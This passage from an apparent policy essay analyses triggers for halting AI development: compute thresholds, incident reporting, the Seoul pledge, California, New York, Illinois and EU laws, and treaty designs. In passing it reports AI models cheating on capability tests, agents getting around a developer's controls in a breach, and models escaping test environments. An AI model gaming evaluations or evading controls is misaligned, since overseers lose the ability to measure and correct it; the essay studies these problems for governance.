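The drafters could also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. If a model's result falls above or below the threshold depending on how cheating is scored, the model could count as over the threshold until there is a better test. That rule would have stopped work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR thought unexceptional. The opposite rule would let a developer continue because its model had cheated too much to be measured.

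Outside testers have less reason than a developer to ignore a worrying result, but they depend on the developer for access. The CTBTO can record the seismic waves from a North Korean nuclear test without North Korea's permission. METR, however, tested GPT-5.6 Sol through access that OpenAI provided, under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on such information, so METR told readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". Evaluators who work inside a company may see more, but they would still have to use the same tests, which give results with wide intervals.

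### Computing power as a substitute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is much easier to measure than danger. A developer knows it roughly before it starts, because it has to plan how many chips to use and for how long. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of words or word fragments it trains on. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold is 10²⁶, the developer has crossed it, and there is no cheating or test awareness to argue about.

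Compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. A very large weather-forecasting model would trigger the clause without endangering anyone. Missed events become more common as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers can match that first model with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. They can also add skills after the main training run, through practice on scored tasks or better software tools, which a count of the original run's compute would leave out. Lowering the threshold every year would catch some of these models, along with many more harmless ones.

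Compute is therefore a better trigger for a mild response, such as a duty to run tests, than for a halt. Outsiders also can't measure it from a distance, as they can an explosion, so they need records from the developer or the chips' owner.

### Incidents as triggers

Painter suggested that once testers can no longer show what a model can't do, future commitments might have to rest on incident reports or on how much people use the model. An incident is the closest thing in AI to a nuclear test because it happens at a particular time and the victim may notice it without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

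An incident can prove that a model did something outside a test, which a test score cannot. But an incident does not always prove that the model is unusually dangerous. If staff misconfigure a network, even an ordinary model can get out, and a trigger clause could then stop all work on the model because of their mistake.

Missed events are the greater worry. If somebody uses a model to help make a weapon, investigators may never learn which model it was, or even that one was used. Incidents can also come too late to be useful triggers. A nuclear test usually kills nobody, but the first incident involving an engineered virus could be the catastrophe that the clause was meant to prevent. A clause would therefore also have to cover near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment without harming anyone.

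Developers are usually the only ones who see a near miss, and a rule that stops their work whenever they report one gives them a reason to keep quiet. Spain faced this problem when it was fined for an error in its deficit figures that it had corrected itself. Developers would have some reason to come forward if the response were milder for incidents they report promptly than for those outsiders uncover.

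## AI laws and proposed international triggers

Lawmakers have used both computing power and incidents as triggers in AI laws, but the required responses are mostly mild. California and New York require a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish certain documents, and to send a report after a serious incident. Neither state requires anyone to stop work because a model is dangerous. Promises to stop have come from companies, sixteen of which made one jointly in 2024.

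### The Seoul pledge

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had agreed to voluntary commitments. According to the copy in AGORA's database of AI policies, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and assess whether its models had crossed them. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

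The Seoul pledge covers development as well as release, and has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". Companies can change their approach if they explain why in public. They may consider "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors" when setting a threshold, so a company could count only the risk it adds to what its rivals already create. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its own pledge to pause, and the Seoul text contained no procedure for another signatory or a government to object.

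At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The American state laws that followed still let the companies choose the trigger event, which shared thresholds would have prevented.

### California

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's own thresholds for identifying a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,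 or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

A law of this kind makes a company follow its own policy but does not specify what that policy must require. Suppose one company's policy requires it to stop training when a model scores 60 or higher on a weapons test, and another's requires its executives to meet. If both companies' models score 65 and both keep training, only the first company has broken the law, provided the second's executives met. The first could have avoided the violation by adopting the second company's wording beforehand. The law would have required it only to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change.

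SB 53 still improves on the Seoul pledge. A promise in a company's framework is enforceable as long as it remains there, and the company may not make materially misleading statements about whether it is keeping that promise. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. Nathan Calvin made this kind of complaint about Anthropic's compliance document.

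The fine is also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would rather pay the maximum fine for one violation than lose a day's sales. So in the formula p × C > G, the cost C has to come mostly from bad publicity and other lawsuits.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would count. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but OpenAI could have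 argued that they exploited a software flaw rather than deceiving anyone.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws generally, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

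### New York's ban on dangerous deployment

New York briefly went further with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through conduct by a model acting on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model, except for training, development and testing.

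This ban was self-executing on paper because it applied without any agency acting first, but in practice the developer would have had to decide first whether its own model was unreasonably risky. The attorney general could then have asked a court for an injunction or for a fine of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations. The court might well have ruled only after the model was in use, and without an agreed test of what "unreasonable" meant. The bill had no waiver, but the attorney general could have chosen not to sue.

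Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment repealed the whole text and replaced it with one close to California's. The new text contained no ban on deployment and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

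Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* (2026) records 19 March as the start of a grace period. New York may therefore have had an eight-day ban on deploying dangerous models, although nobody seems to have tried to enforce it.

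The new version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, much sooner than California does, but it copies California's narrow definition of an incident. The definition in the Act's original version included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have met that definition.

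The amended act dropped New York's rule for dangerous models, but it contains one automatic ban. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty is $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus the unpaid share. The trigger is easy to prove because the state can check whether it has received the form.

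### Audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It resembles the other two laws but, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, it also requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. (Cooley writes that New York's original act also required an annual audit, but the bill passed in June 2025 mentions only an annual review, which the developer could have done itself.) The audits and the duty to have a safety framework both begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

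An auditor makes it harder for a company to break its framework quietly. If the framework requires a halt at a certain test score, the auditor can compare the score with what the company did next. If the framework leaves everything to the chief executive's judgment, an auditor doesn't help much, because almost any decision complies. An annual audit may also come long after a model's release. OpenAI released Astra to the public four weeks after its first doubts about the model. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with the same fines as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

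### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives more power to an outside body, the European Commission. Articles 51 and 52 presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It then has to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. These duties apply automatically, based on a number that the developer can calculate in advance. They are mild enough to impose on a model that later turns out to be harmless.

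A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to meet the duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict it, withdraw it or keep it off the market. The companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they did under the Seoul pledge, but the Commission can ask to see how they applied them.

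Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million.

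It is less certain that the Commission would order a withdrawal. Under the Act, it "may" use these powers but does not have to, even after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under the EU's deficit rules, the Commission could have made fines nearly certain by proposing them, but it never proposed one above zero. It would again face arguments about hardship, this time from European businesses that depend on the model. A withdrawal would also apply only to the EU market, so an American developer could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

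### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures commits a company to stop at a given threshold. Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who finds a serious failure can tell the board, and the company then decides what to do.

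| Instrument | Trigger event | Who makes the finding | What follows without a further decision | Who can waive or loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk stays above the company's own threshold despite safeguards | The company | A promise not to develop or deploy, which nobody can enforce | The company, with a public explanation |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | The company notifies and the Commission can designate a model | Duties to test, reduce risk and report, but no halt | The Commission, if it accepts that a model is an exception |
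| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, an incident, or an event named in the company's framework | The company, or a court if the attorney general sues | Duties to publish and report, and whatever the framework promises | The company can rewrite its framework, and some federal contracts override the law |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Deployment would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company first, then a court | A ban on deployment | Nobody, but the legislature repealed it |
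| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California, plus a missing disclosure statement | As in California, with a state office for the disclosure statement | As in California, plus a ban on operating without the statement | The company can rewrite its framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California | The company, with an outside auditor from 2028 | Duties to publish, report and pay for an audit | Presumably the company, by rewriting its framework |
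| White House accord, 2026 | No danger threshold | The company and its auditor | Nothing | Any signatory, because it is voluntary |

Only one rule in the table barred a company from deploying a model because it was dangerous, and New York has repealed it. The European Commission can also bar such a deployment in Europe, but it has to decide to do so each time.

### A treaty that would halt training

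A company that stops under a state or European law may fall behind a developer in another country, so several proposals would have governments agree on the trigger.

In a May 2024 policy paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged companies to make if-then commitments for what they called red-line capabilities, and asked governments to prepare to halt development if worrying capabilities appeared. They favoured policies that take effect automatically at set milestones. Strict rules would apply soon if AI advanced quickly and would relax if it did not, so people who disagreed about the speed of progress could support the same policy.

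The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would decide when AI had reached that point. The Observatory chose them because they know how to test models and are independent of the private laboratories.

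The institutes are not independent of their governments, however. If American companies are ahead and their newest model may have crossed the line, the American institute would be asking its own government to give up a lead. China's institute would have the opposite incentive, because a halt would give Chinese companies time to catch up. The 2024 proposal does not specify how the institutes would settle a disagreement, and whether the clause works would largely depend on that.

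The table compares four rules, using invented figures. The leader's institute has a 20% chance of declaring a real crossing and a 2% chance of declaring one that hasn't happened. For the rival's institute, the chances are 90% and 50%. For institutes in three other countries, which have less at stake, they are 80% and 10% each. All five institutes decide independently.

| Who must declare the threshold crossed | Chance of a halt after a real crossing | Chance of a halt without one |
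|---|---|---|
| The leader's institute | 20% | 2% |
| Both the leader's and the rival's | 18% | 1% |
| Either the leader's or the rival's | 92% | 51% |
| Two of the three other institutes | 90% | 3% |

The treaty is nearly useless if the leader decides whether the trigger has been met, and the leader will not accept it if the rival can act alone. In this example, other countries' institutes are the best choice to make that decision, but they can test only what the leader lets them see. A government that objected to a halt could deny them access and then say that they had no evidence.

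The drafters could treat a refusal of access as crossing the threshold. A refusal would be easy to establish, as Japan's refusal of the gun limit was in the 1930s.

The leading state could still ignore the finding or leave the treaty, as the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. If the other states kept their own companies from training, the leader's advantage would grow, so they would probably let training resume too. They could restrict trade in chips or chipmaking machines, but this would hurt some of them as well. They could not count on the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. A reversed vote like the one in the Iran snapback would get around the veto, but both countries would have to accept it beforehand, knowing they were its most likely targets.

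The proposal also includes an exception that would let a company continue to build general-purpose AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year (one chance in 50,000), a level the proposers say society accepts for nuclear reactors. If the only evidence were a clean operating record, the company would need about 150,000 model-years without an accident to be 95% confident of meeting the standard. Reactor engineers can instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. No company could therefore use the exception unless the regulator accepted the company's own estimate, in which case every company could.

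### How a state could bind itself

A leading state would have to convince the others that it would keep such a promise after its lead had grown. Patell and Guest describe two difficulties with a related American promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government may intend to keep its word now, but its leaders may be replaced or may want different things once they have the power to get them.

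Spending money to show good faith does not solve either problem. Suppose a government pays 100 units now to look trustworthy and would gain 1,000 units by breaking the promise later. A government that plans to break the promise will still pay, because it comes out 900 units ahead, so other countries cannot use the payment to distinguish it from a government that pays and plans to keep its word.

A deposit works better in principle. The state could place assets in escrow with a third party and get them back only if it kept its promise. The penalty would not depend on American voters punishing a broken promise or on other countries keeping any influence. But the deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating, which means more than 1,000 units in the example. Patell and Guest doubt that any material loss would be large enough to restrain a state that expected to dominate the world. They also note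 that such deposits have little precedent.

A more ambitious option is to make an AI commitment physically difficult to break. A country could build only AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the operator asks. Other countries would then have to verify that every known system met these limits and that there were no secret systems. For the United States, this could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that meets these limits might help build a successor without them.

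Patell and Guest are more hopeful when other countries are unsure whether AI could bring such dominance, or whether the United States would abuse it. Reassurance then has to lower their fear only enough to prevent a war, and may have to last only until they catch up. Several weak measures together could be sufficient. A promise to halt training needs stronger assurance, because each side must believe that the other has stopped. But if governments make the promise before anyone has a large lead, the gain from breaking it is still small enough for an ordinary penalty to outweigh.

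### Evaluators and a hotline

In July 2026, employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

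Embedded evaluators could supply evidence that a treaty's institutes would otherwise lack. They may see a company's unpublished test results and notice if it delays a finding. But they work there at the company's invitation, and under the plan the company still decides whether to stop. A government could change this by making access a condition of selling a model and requiring evaluators to report directly to a regulator.

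The American and Chinese governments have agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks, but not to a treaty. The United States announced both on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported. It called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident triggers a message through the channel, but neither government has committed to halt anything in response.

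A quick message could still matter if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, since the victim might otherwise take it for a deliberate attack. The two governments could later use the same channel to give formal notice under a treaty. However, a government that discovers an incident at one of its own companies has a reason to keep quiet, especially if the other government has not noticed it.

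### The case against early triggers

During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, an article in Transformer described three positions on if-then commitments. Some people want companies to make them voluntarily. Others want the law to require companies to write and keep commitments but let the companies decide the content, as SB 1047 would have done. A third group wants governments to write the commitments. The article supported the second position, arguing that it was premature to put particular commitments into law because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or how to reduce the danger.

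Later events support much of this caution. For instance, a legislator who had relied on METR's time horizons would have had to choose between 11 hours and more than 270 hours for the same model. A threshold that stops harmless work would also do real harm, and after one or two false alarms companies would find it easier to persuade a legislature to repeal it.

Even a simple numerical threshold can go out of date. New York's original act covered a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs (a technique called distillation) if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act dropped this provision, so a distilled model can have many of its parent's abilities and stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will assess every year whether the definitions need updating and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The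 department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The European Commission can adjust the EU's compute threshold without a new act of parliament.

People who want a halt now object to triggers for the opposite reason. A threshold permits everyone to race up to it, and they doubt that companies would stop there. Any delay in arranging the halt would make this worse, because time horizons have recently been doubling about every four months. If abilities kept growing at that pace and a halt took two months to arrange after the threshold was crossed, abilities would be about 40% beyond it when work stopped. Drafters could set the threshold lower to allow for this, but that would cause more false alarms.

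Waiting for better tests is also risky. Transformer warned that if legislators began only after a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, a law might take another 24 months. It also argued that companies would ignore promises that nobody enforced, and cited reports of rushed safety tests at OpenAI. Before it knows the right threshold, a legislature can decide who will test the models, how soon they must report and what happens if the result is unclear. New York's regulator can add reporting and publication requirements without a new law, but the amended act does not let it order a company to withhold a model.
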